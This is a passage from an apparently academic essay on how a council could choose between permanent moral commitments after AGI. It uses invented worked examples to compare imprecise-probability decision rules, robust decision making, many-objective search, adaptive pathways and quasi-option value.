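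Short list easily passes a similar test, although it isn't best in any of the six cases. With equal credences, a coin toss between Division and No commitment is worth 31.7 + 38.3p, and Short list is worth 43.3 + 38.3p, so Short list is 11.7 points better whatever p is. If careless drafting lowered every Short list score by 15 points, E-admissibility would forbid Short list, but maximality would still permit it.

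In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) prefers maximality on balance, but claims only that nobody can rule it out. He concedes that it is strange for a rule to permit an option that isn't best under any probability the chooser takes seriously. One of his complaints about E-admissibility is that it doesn't treat pairs of options consistently. In the example with the two orders, it permits the compromise when the only alternative is order A or the only alternative is order B, but forbids it when both are available. Supporters of order A could therefore get the compromise forbidden by insisting that order B remain an option.

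Mogensen's other complaint is that E-admissibility rules out some common preferences that he thinks may well be reasonable. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black makes both preferred bets strictly better, so E-admissibility can't accommodate these preferences, but maximality can.

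Maximality also depends on the list of options, since a new option can beat one of two previously permitted options under every assignment without beating the other. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choice should depend on the available alternatives and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Mogensen objects that the lowest-value rule requires people to act as if the worst expected score were the correct one. The rule can also lead them to pay to avoid free information.

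### Rules that permit almost anything

Under maximality, the council prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected score under every member of the set. It is indifferent only if the expected scores are equal under every member. In all other cases the options are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If Division and Short list were equally good, adding one point to every Short list score would make the council prefer Short list. With p between 0.1 and 0.9, they are incomparable and remain so after the extra point. Adding three points instead would put Short list ahead for every p, so the council would prefer it.

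Incomparability may be very common. Mogensen compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a young child for roughly $4,500, with donating to Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. The malaria charity looks clearly better on immediate effects, but the long-run effects are uncertain. Saving children may make the population larger or smaller, and either could help or harm later people. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh all other effects. If at least one reasonable probability assignment favours Make-A-Wish, maximality permits either donation.

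Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In simple cluelessness, the evidence is symmetrical. Picking up a pen with the left hand might cause a typhoon centuries later, but so might picking it up with the right, and people can reasonably treat the two possibilities as equally likely. In complex cluelessness, different pieces of evidence point in different directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. Decisions about permanent institutions clearly involve complex cluelessness.

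Unawareness makes the problem worse, because some of the most important consequences may never have occurred to anyone. A council could add a catch-all case for "everything we haven't thought of", but it wouldn't know how to score it. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that once people take unawareness seriously, they have no impartial reason to prefer any strategy to any other. In the example table, Division's 3.3-point lead is the main thing keeping Welfare order off the permitted list, so an allowance of four points for unforeseen effects is enough to return it to the list.

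People often respond to unawareness by recommending that we leave options open for later generations, who will know more. This is plausible, but the effects of leaving options open are also largely unforeseen, and they include whatever a badly behaved successor does with that freedom.

A rule that permits several options does little harm in everyday choices, because people can pick one and later change their minds. But here the council would be picking arbitrarily between futures that nobody can undo, and a critic can fairly call a rule useless if it doesn't help the council choose between them.

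### Ways to choose anyway

The obvious remedy is a default against irreversible acts. The council would make a permanent commitment only if it beat No commitment under every member of the set. With equal credences and p between 0.1 and 0.9, none of the permanent options passes this test, so the council would not make one. If the council could rule out values of p above 0.78, Short list would pass.

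This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it assumes that fixing nothing is reversible. The "No commitment" option has an expected score of only 21 if p is 0.1, partly because somebody else might take permanent control. Levi's own theory breaks ties differently. According to Schervish and colleagues, it applies E-admissibility first, then further considerations such as how secure each option is. If an option's security is its lowest expected score, the council picks Division. These two reasonable tie-breakers give openness indices of 1.00 and 0.25.

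Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy, called bracketing, in 2025. Altruists set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. A donor would count the child saved from malaria but not the distant effects on population. A permanent commitment is a much harder case, because almost all of its consequences are distant.

The council could bracket moral views instead of consequences, although this goes beyond the original proposal. Under total welfare, Short list is better than Division for every p in the range, but under suffering-first and self-government, the verdict depends on p. Setting aside the two unclear verdicts favours Short list. But then total welfare alone decides the question, and adherents of suffering-first would want to know why their view was set aside just because it is sensitive to how badly things might go.

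Under maximality, a single member of the credal set can block a preference, however strongly the others support it. Defenders of maximality can reply that all members are equally credible, since the council should already have discarded any that were less so. The economist and philosopher Brian Hill instead proposes adding degrees of confidence to the credal set. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) holds that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it can play a role in the decision.

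Suppose the council is slightly confident that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, more confident that it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and very confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.9. For a minor decision with the same pattern of scores, the council can use the narrowest range, and all four rules pick Short list. For a more serious decision, it uses the middle range, where the lowest-value rule still picks Short list and maximality permits only Short list and No commitment. A permanent commitment requires the widest range, where the lowest-value rule picks Division and maximality permits all three options.

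The maxim is sensible, but the result is disappointing. It offers the most guidance when little is at stake, and in this example a council that combines it with the lowest-value rule becomes more willing to fix everything as the stakes rise. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, accepts that preferences are indeterminate when confidence falls short of the stakes. He gives two strategies for choosing anyway, one of which is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the approach compares well with other alternatives to precise probabilities.

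Climate science provides a working example of graded confidence. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill examine how a decision model could use such statements. They also made a related proposal for making the IPCC's language more systematic, and their *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025) answers a critic who recommended against adopting it.

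The IPCC bases its confidence on the quality of the evidence and on how much experts agree. A council could perhaps grade its beliefs about p similarly. Grading its credences in moral theories would be much harder, because there are no measurements and the experts have disagreed for centuries.

### Elga's case for sharp credences

Elga thinks the approach is a mistake. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5.

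Suppose someone cares only about money and has a credence in H that runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60 per cent, and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so a permissive rule allows this person to decline each bet. They can therefore turn down the $5 that the two bets together guarantee without breaking the rule, even if they knew both offers were coming. Elga finds this absurd. A person with a precise credence would always accept at least one of the bets.

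Suppose one charter for space settlement gains 15 points under total welfare and loses 10 under self-government, and the next does the reverse. Together they gain 5 points under each view. A council unsure between the two views could reject the charters one at a time, even though accepting both would have been better under either view.

Elga considers several repairs and objects to each. If a chooser acts on the midpoint of the range, they would value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, which is as falsely precise as a credence of exactly 45 per cent. Another proposal is that choosing narrows a person's credences, but then putting on a raincoat would have to make them more confident of rain. Others say that rationality requires people to follow plans, or to avoid bad sequences of choices. Elga replies that when bet B is offered, its consequences are the same whether or not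 the person has already declined bet A, so somebody who cares only about money can't be required to treat the two situations differently.

The lowest-value rule avoids Elga's objection if the chooser thinks ahead. If they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. If they decline bet A, they will also decline bet B, whose lowest expected value is a loss of $7.50. They can foresee this, so they accept both. Elga's paper had listed a rule of this type, due to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, among those that fail. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) begins with that passage.

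A council that uses maximality also has a reasonable answer, which is to compare whole plans instead of single offers. Declining both bets is $5 worse than accepting both under every probability function in the set, so maximality forbids that plan. Elga's objection about bet B has less force against an institution, which can publish a plan, keep records and hold its members to what they agreed. The council still has to accept that a series of permissible decisions can add up to an impermissible plan, but a civilisation that makes many commitments over a long period should probably accept that anyway.

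Sharp credences wouldn't remove the arbitrariness from the council's choice either. Elga explicitly says that the same evidence may allow more than one precise credence. With equal credences in the three views, a council member who sets p at 0.15 should divide everything permanently, and a colleague who sets it at 0.85 should fix nothing. By Elga's standard, both could be rational. If the evidence doesn't favour 0.15 over 0.85, making each member pick a number only moves the arbitrary step from choosing an option to choosing a probability. The same objection applies to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, which shares the title of Elga's paper and relies on that paper to dismiss the argument from unawareness.

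## Robust decision making and plans that adapt

A council using any of the criteria so far judges a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, a planning method from RAND, analysts revise the list when an option fails.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, present robust decision making as a way to choose actions today that would serve our long-term interests, without forecasting the distant future. Failures of prediction, such as the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* study and the unforeseen end of the Cold War, had discouraged most analysts from looking more than a few decades ahead. They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared to the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios, judged by "the many value systems held by different parties to the decision". This use of many value systems makes the method a natural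 candidate for choosing between rival moral theories, although the parties they had in mind were stakeholders in public policy.

### The procedure

The analysis runs in a loop:

1. Analysts and decision makers frame the problem under four headings, known as XLRM. X stands for uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, L for the policy levers they can pull, R for the relationships that connect actions to results, usually a computer model, and M for the measures of success.
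2. A computer runs the model hundreds to millions of times. Each run combines one strategy with one guess about how the world works.
3. The analysts score every run on every measure.
4. They look for the conditions under which a promising strategy does badly.
5. They redesign the strategy to cope with those conditions, and run everything again.

People are good at spotting patterns and inventing strategies, but they also tend to ignore inconvenient facts, so robust decision making uses a computer to search for counterexamples to whatever they propose.

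The loop shows the trade-offs but does not determine which plan to choose. Someone still has to decide how much of one good to give up for another, and the analysts need a criterion, usually regret, to define when a plan does badly.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for the sides of the debate. They simulated economic growth, population and environmental damage over the twenty-first century and judged the results by four measures. One considered only human development in rich countries, while another covered the whole world and included the environment. The team first tried fixed near-term policies, from continuing current policy to a crash effort to cut pollution, and found that none was robust. They then tried setting a pollution target for later decision makers to meet. This did better but could be very expensive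 in some futures. Adding a safety valve that relaxed the target if it cost too much made the strategy robust. They then looked for the futures in which it did worst and tested it against deliberately surprising ones.

This result is awkward for supporters of permanent commitments, because the strategy worked by changing. But it comes from one simple model of one century, and the strategies dealt with pollution rather than tyranny or mass suffering.

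### Finding out where an option fails

Planners call the fourth step scenario discovery. A large study may include thousands of runs in which a strategy fails, too many for a list to be useful. Analysts instead want a short description of the conditions most of these failures share, such as "growth is fast and clean technology improves slowly".

A common tool is the patient rule induction method (PRIM). The algorithm starts with a box that contains every run, with one dimension for each uncertainty. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. Analysts judge the resulting box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures. A smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage.

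The example table is small enough to do this by hand. If 50 counts as good enough, Short list fails in two of the six cases. The description "later deliberation goes badly" includes both failures and one case in which Short list passes, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density is 67 per cent. Adding "and total welfare is not the right theory" raises the density to 100 per cent. Making no commitment fails in exactly the three cases where deliberation goes badly. Welfare order fails whenever total welfare is not the right theory, however deliberation goes.

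These descriptions suggest different remedies. A council that worries about bad deliberation can try to prevent it, for example by making coups harder. But it can't make total welfare the right moral theory, so the only way to repair Welfare order is to change what the order contains.

Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy is an example of the conditional answers that real applications produce. They simulated an economy in which many different buyers choose between old and new energy technologies, and compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for new technology under many combinations of assumptions. Neither policy was better in every case, but the combined policy tended to do better if buyers differed widely in what they wanted from new technology and if early adoption helped later buyers by lowering the technology's price or showing how well it worked. A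 government could then debate whether those conditions hold, which is easier than debating every simulated future separately.

### A lake and three worldviews

The published work closest to the council's problem studies the lake problem, a standard test case in this field. In it, a town earns money from activities that pollute an imaginary lake. The lake can absorb some pollution, but past a certain level it tips into a degraded state, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

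In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) object that quantitative tools usually assume a single framing of the problem, although the parties may disagree about what the problem is. They built a new version of the lake model and analysed it from three worldviews taken from cultural theory, an account of social conflict associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Roughly, egalitarians see nature as fragile, hierarchists see it as safe within limits that experts can manage, and individualists see it as resilient and trust markets.

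A worldview in this analysis therefore includes beliefs as well as values. It determines the model's uncertain parameters, some of its relationships and the measures of success. The possible measures included how often the lake stays healthy, the peak level of pollution, total economic output, and unemployment in the town's traditional and new industries. Hierarchists and individualists both favoured regulation that adapts to the state of the lake:

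regulation = b(x − x*) + cW

where x is the recent level of pollution, x* is the target, W is a warning that pollution is nearing the dangerous level, and b and c set how strongly the regulator responds to each. The alternative was a fixed level of regulation, whatever happens to the lake. The town could also pay for job training.

A search algorithm found the best available policies for each worldview separately. It ran for 10,000 iterations and tested candidates on 100 random versions of a 100-step history. Total economic output under the resulting policies ranged from about 350 to 530 on the model's scale. Lempert and Turner then arranged the results in what they call a utopia–dystopia matrix, which shows how the policies chosen for one worldview would turn out if another were correct. They used the matrix to reframe the problem and look for adaptive strategies that would be acceptable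 by each worldview's own standards.

The same kind of matrix works for the three camps in the example, if each has its own beliefs about p, the chance that later deliberation goes well. Suppose that adherents of total welfare put p at 0.5, those of suffering-first are pessimists who put it at 0.1, and those of self-government are optimists who put it at 0.9. The invented scores then give:

| Option | Judged by total welfare | Judged by suffering-first | Judged by self-government |
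| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Division | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short list | 65 | 44 | 80.5 |
| No commitment | 55 | 13 | 87 |

The total welfare camp most wants Welfare order, the suffering-first camp wants Division, and the self-government camp wants no commitment at all. Short list is every camp's second choice. It scores about 6 points below the favourite for the suffering-first and self-government camps, but 25 points below for the total welfare camp, so that camp has the most reason to hold out. All three camps can see this without changing their minds about morality or p.

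This is a good way to help camps negotiate, but it is less suitable for a council that is unsure which theory is right. Bundling values with beliefs leaves out combinations that the council should consider, such as the suffering-first theory being right in a world where deliberation goes well. The council should score every moral theory under every factual assumption, as the original six-case table does.

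### Compromise without agreement

In the commentary *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) welcomes the separate treatment of worldviews because agreement reached in a meeting often doesn't last. People who change their preferences during deliberation typically change them back when they return to their own groups. In her experience, compromises last longer if they don't require anyone to adopt new values.

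Her evidence is a three-year project on landslides in a small Italian town. Researchers interviewed 43 people and grouped their views into three stories. In one, the cause was the industrialisation of the mountain and the remedy was parks and hiking trails. In another, the cause was heavier rain and the remedy was concrete barriers. In the third, money was the real constraint, and it might be cheapest to relocate a few homes. Residents chose the story closest to their own view and revised it. Each group then designed its preferred plan with technical experts, and the groups negotiated a compromise that combined measures from their plans.

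Permanence makes the Toad problem worse. The townspeople can reopen their compromise if they regret it, but delegates who agreed to a permanent commitment could change their minds again at home, after binding everyone who would ever live. This favours asking delegates to settle on commitments that each camp would accept for its own reasons, and it counts against any procedure that works by converting the delegates.

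Linnerooth-Bayer also asks whether such sophisticated tools might keep ordinary people from taking part. Paul Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, goes further and argues that the added complexity of Lempert and Turner's approach makes the results harder for people to understand and trust. He would ask stakeholders what concerns them and then build a model to address those concerns, instead of starting with three worldviews from social theory. The same criticism applies to the three moral views in the example, since philosophers' categories may fit most people's convictions badly.

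### From three worldviews to 49

In *Implementing societal values as drivers for performance indicators to improve resilience analysis*, Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2022), three engineers at the German Aerospace Center, replaced the worldviews with more specific values. In their first version, which they describe as a proof of concept, even slight changes in values could make the lake model behave very differently.

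In the next version, *Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023) used four values: wealth, novelty, conformity to rules and protection of nature. Each can have low, medium or high importance. Wealth and protection of nature are opposites, so they can't both be high or both be low, and the same goes for novelty and conformity. Each pair therefore has seven possible combinations, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 "value personas".

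The personas' values also determine the kind of regulation they get. If S is the importance of novelty and N the importance of nature, each scored −1, 0 or 1, the weight on fixed regulation is

μ = 0.5 − 0.25S + 0.25N

and adaptive regulation gets the remaining 1 − μ. A persona that cares a lot about nature and dislikes novelty has a μ of 1, so its regulation never changes. One with the opposite values has a μ of 0 and relies entirely on the adaptive rule.

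Every persona with fully fixed regulation did very badly economically, and none with fully adaptive regulation did. But the values that produced fixed regulation also gave the lake a very low tolerance for pollution, which Schönwandt and colleagues suspect held the economy back. The comparison therefore can't show how fixed and adaptive regulation would perform on the same lake.

The study has other weaknesses. Its copies of the original three worldviews produced results that differed noticeably from Lempert and Turner's, even with the same parameters. For example, the egalitarian search found a single strategy where the original had found a range. The team used different optimisation software and didn't know the original random seed. They also stopped each search at 10,000 iterations to save computation, although their tests suggested a minimum of 20,000, and about 80,000 for every search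 to settle.

The best policies for the 49 personas differed widely, and the study left it to later work to find one that all of them could accept. A council should expect the same difficulty. The three moral views in the matrix above share a second choice, but 49 views might not.

### Searching without adding up values

Many-objective search is for problems with far too many possible strategies for people to design each one themselves. An evolutionary algorithm generates strategies, keeps the better ones, varies and recombines them, and repeats. It keeps the measures separate, so it never needs an exchange rate between them. It discards a strategy only if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining strategies make up the Pareto front, where improving one measure means losing something on another.

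In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) applied this method to the lake. The usual approach had been to combine all the town's aims into one number in advance and maximise expected utility. They found that this could hide the trade-off between phosphorus in the water and economic benefits. The strategy it recommended also did far worse on every objective when they tested it against a wider range of assumptions. Many-objective search found strategies that balanced the aims and held up better.

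In their procedure, stakeholders state their preferences only after seeing the trade-offs, by choosing the lowest performance they would accept on each measure. The analysts then test which strategies still meet those levels when the assumptions change. If none does, they revise either the levels or the formulation of the problem.

In the example, with each moral view treated as a separate measure, the search keeps different options at different values of p. Each cell gives the expected scores under total welfare, suffering-first and self-government.

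| Option | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 90 / 30 / 20, kept | 90 / 30 / 20, kept | 90 / 30 / 20, kept |
| Division | 50 / 50 / 50, kept | 50 / 50 / 50, discarded | 50 / 50 / 50, discarded |
| Short list | 53 / 44 / 44.5, kept | 65 / 60 / 62.5, kept | 77 / 76 / 80.5, discarded |
| No commitment | 27 / 13 / 23, discarded | 55 / 45 / 55, discarded | 83 / 77 / 87, kept |

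Welfare order is never eliminated because no other option reaches 90 under total welfare. A council maximising expected value with equal credences would never choose it. Keeping the values separate therefore retains an option that is excellent under one view and dreadful under the others. Adding more moral theories would not eliminate it either, because it would still score best under total welfare. The stakeholders would have to exclude it through their minimum standards, for example by requiring a score of at least 40 under every view.

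When people represent rival camps, showing them the trade-offs first lets them choose standards that block an option they oppose. With p at 0.1, for example, someone who wants to block Division can see that requiring a score of at least 51 under any one view is enough. People who set their standards before seeing the scores would have to guess what minimum to require.

The table also shows a weakness that Eker and Kwakkel (2017) set out to fix in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*. In the original method, the algorithm searches under one reference scenario, and analysts test only the options it selects under other assumptions. If the reference scenario has p at 0.9, Short list is never tested, even though it holds up much better than No commitment when p is lower.

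Eker and Kwakkel instead search under several scenarios. They generate many scenarios at random, keep those in which every outcome falls in the worse half of its range, and then pick a small set of these that differ from each other as much as possible. On the lake problem, this produced more robust strategies and a wider variety of trade-offs than searching under the reference scenario alone. A council could do the same with p and any other assumption about how institutions behave.

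Some climate and energy research comes close to using ethical principles as measures. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) notes that energy models commonly have one principle built in, economic efficiency, which it traces back to the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Maximising the total often distributes benefits very unequally. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a climate model called JUSTICE to look for Pareto-optimal policies, test them under many climate and economic assumptions, and examine who gains and who loses. These are still disputes about how to share energy, income and climate damage. The value of self-government would be much harder to put into such a model, because it depends on who makes the decisions.

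### Signposts and triggers

In an adaptive plan, the planners decide in advance how they will respond to what they learn. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set out one such method, adaptive pathways, in 2013. Planners using it map possible sequences of actions and mark where each action would stop being good enough. They then choose signposts, which are things to monitor, and triggers, the readings at which they will switch to another path. A coastal city might track the sea level and begin work on a new barrier once the water has risen by a set amount. Because building takes years, the trigger has to come well before the old defences fail.

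The adaptive rule for the lake works similarly. The pollution level is the signpost, and the regulator learns from the warning that the dangerous level is near.

A council could start with No commitment and switch to the prohibitions on the Short list if it saw signs that deliberation was going badly. How well this works depends on the alarm. Let d be the probability that it sounds in time if deliberation is going badly, and f the probability of a false alarm if deliberation is going well. With equal credences in the three views, No commitment scores 8.3 points more than Short list on average if deliberation goes well and 30 points less if it goes badly. Waiting for the alarm therefore beats adopting the prohibitions at once if

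8.3p(1 − f) > 30(1 − p)(1 − d)

With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the alarm has to catch at least 75 per cent of failures if p is 0.5, and about 92 per cent if p is 0.25.

Even that assumes the council can still act when the trigger is met. Leaders who have secured their power for ten years, and plan to use those years to secure the next twenty, would be deciding whether to adopt prohibitions against themselves. A useful trigger would have to be met before the first ten years began, when the evidence is weakest and a false alarm is most likely.

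No comparable signpost exists for moral mistakes, because monitoring can show that an institution has stopped doing what its founders wanted, but not that their goals were wrong. If people build Welfare order and total welfare turns out to be the wrong theory, happiness stays high and every measurement indicates that the plan is working. The inhabitants might not complain either, if their designers gave them preferences that fit the order.

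### Running the procedure on permanent commitments

For the council, the measures would be separate scores under each moral theory. The levers would be the four options and variations on them, such as longer or shorter lists of prohibitions. The uncertainties would include p and the ways institutions might fail. The relationships would have to come from a model of how societies develop after AGI.

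Take one institutional failure as an example. The scores for Short list assume that the prohibitions hold even if deliberation goes badly. Now let them hold with probability r in that case, and otherwise give Short list the same scores as No commitment. The council asks for an expected score of at least 55 under every view. Welfare order and Division never meet this standard (though Division would always meet a standard of 50). The other two options meet it only if p is high enough:

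| Option | Lowest p that meets the standard |
| --- | --- |
| Short list, prohibitions certain to hold (r = 1) | 0.38 |
| Short list, prohibitions as likely as not to hold (r = 0.5) | 0.57 |
| No commitment | 0.63 |
| Short list, prohibitions certain to collapse (r = 0) | 0.67 |

Suffering-first is the hardest view to satisfy in every row. Prohibitions that fail when people need them are worse than none, because they still hinder people when deliberation goes well. With these numbers, Short list passes more easily than No commitment only if r is above about 0.24.

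The analysts would now redesign the option. They might add an amendment procedure so that later people could correct badly written prohibitions, though a would-be tyrant could exploit it too. If the procedure recovered half of the points that the prohibitions lose when deliberation goes well, but lowered r from 1 to 0.8, the list would need p to be at least 0.44 instead of 0.38. It would do better in good futures but fail in more of the bad ones. The analysts can show the council this trade-off, but the council would have to decide whether to accept it.

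The model is the hardest part to supply. FAIR, the climate component of JUSTICE, reproduces the historical climate record, which gives people some reason to trust it. A model of moral opinion over the next ten thousand years has no comparable record to be checked against. Defenders of robust decision making can fairly answer that their models are meant to generate possibilities, not predictions. Lempert and colleagues hope for a range of futures so wide that one of them will be close enough to whatever happens. But if every model leaves out the same mechanism, or a moral theory that nobody has thought of, running them a million times won't reveal the omission, and a strategy that passes 99 per cent of the runs may look far safer than it is.

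Analysts also have little experience using these methods over long horizons. They have applied them to urban water supplies, aircraft design and coordinating four cities' responses to drought, where results arrive within a working lifetime. Lempert and colleagues set out to shape a century, and less than a quarter of it has passed.

They also assume that future people will make their own decisions, which they describe as a defining feature of the long term. They aim to choose near-term actions that shape later generations' options. Welfare order and Division take most of those decisions away. On a map of pathways, No commitment leads to each of the other three options, and Short list leads to whatever its prohibitions allow, but no path leads out of Welfare order or Division. An adaptive plan could include either one only as its last step, and any signposts after that step would have no triggers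 attached.

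## What each criterion says about waiting and learning

A council that makes no permanent commitment today can still make one later, when it may know more about which moral theory is right. But someone else may take control while it waits. The criteria differ on how much of this risk is worth accepting for a chance to learn. Under some of them, the council would even give something up to avoid learning, or abandon its own plans.

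### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner can develop now or later but can never restore. If the planner will later learn more about the benefits of preservation, leaving the land alone has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

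Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation with two periods, in which the planner learns the true benefits at the start of the second. The extra value of not developing in the first period is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the expected value. In the first term, the planner learns the facts and then picks the better use. In the second, the planner picks whichever use is better on average. The difference can't be negative. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value because "option value" already had another meaning, though many economists now use the shorter name. Fisher shows that it has the same form as the value of postponing an investment in a factory.

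Uncertainty and irreversibility create this value only if there is also an opportunity to learn, according to the OECD. Moral inquiry may offer little such opportunity, since philosophers have disagreed about the main theories for centuries. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". If some moral knowledge comes only from living under an arrangement, a council can't acquire it just by waiting. It would have to try the arrangement on a small scale for a limited time.

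In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result, that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for someone who maximises expected value. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate it with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 on average. A person who first learns which urn it is can bet only when the marble is sure to be black, which raises the average to 1.5. In Good's general proof, a person without the information has to choose one option for all the possible findings. A person with it can choose the best option for each finding, so their average result is at least as high as that of any single option.

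Moral arguments can be valuable even though they rarely settle anything with certainty. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to a form of uncertain evidence.

### Two theories and a risk of seizure

Suppose the council gives theories A and B a credence of one half each. Fixing one now yields 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A permanent half-and-half division yields 50 either way. If the council waits, it learns the truth with probability q, but a hostile group seizes control with probability r, which yields 0. If the council keeps control but learns nothing, it divides everything. These numbers are invented, like those in the example table.

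Waiting is worth

(1 − r)[100q + 50(1 − q)] = 50(1 − r)(1 + q)

and each immediate option is worth 50. Waiting therefore has the higher expected value if r is below q/(1 + q). With an even chance of learning the truth, the council should accept a risk of seizure of up to one third. With a 10 per cent chance, it should accept about 9 per cent. Even if the truth is certain to emerge, the limit is one half.

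The limit also falls if the council already favours one theory, because it then has less to learn. With a credence of 0.9 in theory A and q at 0.5, waiting is worthwhile only if r is below about 5 per cent. If a seizure scored −100 instead of 0, the limit at equal credences would also fall, from one third to one seventh.

Being able to wait again does not change the limit if each round has the same q and r, but it raises the value of waiting when the risk is low. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.1, one round of waiting is worth 67.5. Waiting until the truth emerges is worth about 82, even though the total chance of a seizure rises to 18 per cent.

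Minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value when the choice is between waiting and Division. The best score under each theory is 100, so Division has a regret of 50 and waiting has an expected regret of 100 − 50(1 − r)(1 + q). But fixing one theory has a regret of 100 if the other is right, so a council using minimax regret prefers waiting to fixing either theory whenever r is below 1, even if the risk of seizure is 90 per cent. This preference is hard to defend, since fixing either theory has an even chance of being completely right. The council could avoid it by tossing a coin to decide which theory to fix, which has an expected regret of 50 under both.

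These figures average over the chance of a seizure. If the council instead treats "a seizure would happen" as a separate case, waiting has a regret of 100 in that case, and the council divides everything, however small r is. Maximin leads to the same choice. This is a serious weakness of both rules, because a council with no trustworthy estimate of r may have no better way to describe the problem.

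Under robust satisficing, the answer depends on the threshold. If a score of 50 is good enough, Division is certain to succeed, so the council has no reason to take a risk. If the score must be above 50, Division always fails. The council then has a one-half chance of success if it guesses now, and a chance of (1 − r)(1 + q)/2 if it waits and guesses only if it has learned nothing. Waiting is again better if r is below q/(1 + q).

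### Doubt about the danger and doubt about morality

Imprecise probabilities can favour either waiting or acting, depending on what the council is unsure about. The table gives the lowest expected score of each option when q is 0.5. The risk of seizure is 0.2 where it is known and ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 where it is imprecise. An imprecise credence in theory A ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

| What is imprecise | Fix theory A | Division | Wait |
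| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Risk of seizure | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Credence in theory A | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The lowest-value rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected score, selects waiting if the council is unsure only about morality. If the council is also unsure about the risk, the rule selects Division, whose result doesn't depend on morality or the risk. Maximality would permit both Division and waiting when only the risk is imprecise, because the expected score of waiting could then be anywhere from 30 to 67.5, which includes values above and below Division's.

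Economists have found the same split in studies of irreversible investment. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, consider a project that costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by 50 per cent in each of two periods, and the investor values a payoff one period away at a fifth of its size. Suppose the value has risen once, to 150. Investing now yields 5. Investing after a second rise, to 225, would yield 80. If the probability of that rise is one half, waiting is worth 8 now, so the investor waits. If the investor thinks the probability could be as low as one quarter and assumes the worst, waiting is worth only 4, so they invest at once.

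*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) reaches the opposite conclusion for a firm that must build a factory to use its patent. The firm doesn't know the probability of a boom. A slump hurts the firm if it has already built, but if it has waited, it can choose not to build. Assuming the worst therefore lowers the value of building now more than it lowers the value of waiting, so the firm is more likely to wait.

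Miao and Wang explain that doubt about what will happen during the wait speeds up the decision, while doubt about the payoff after acting can delay it. With both, the result depends on which is greater. A moral commitment involves a great deal of both, so the council can't determine whether to hurry by appealing to caution alone.

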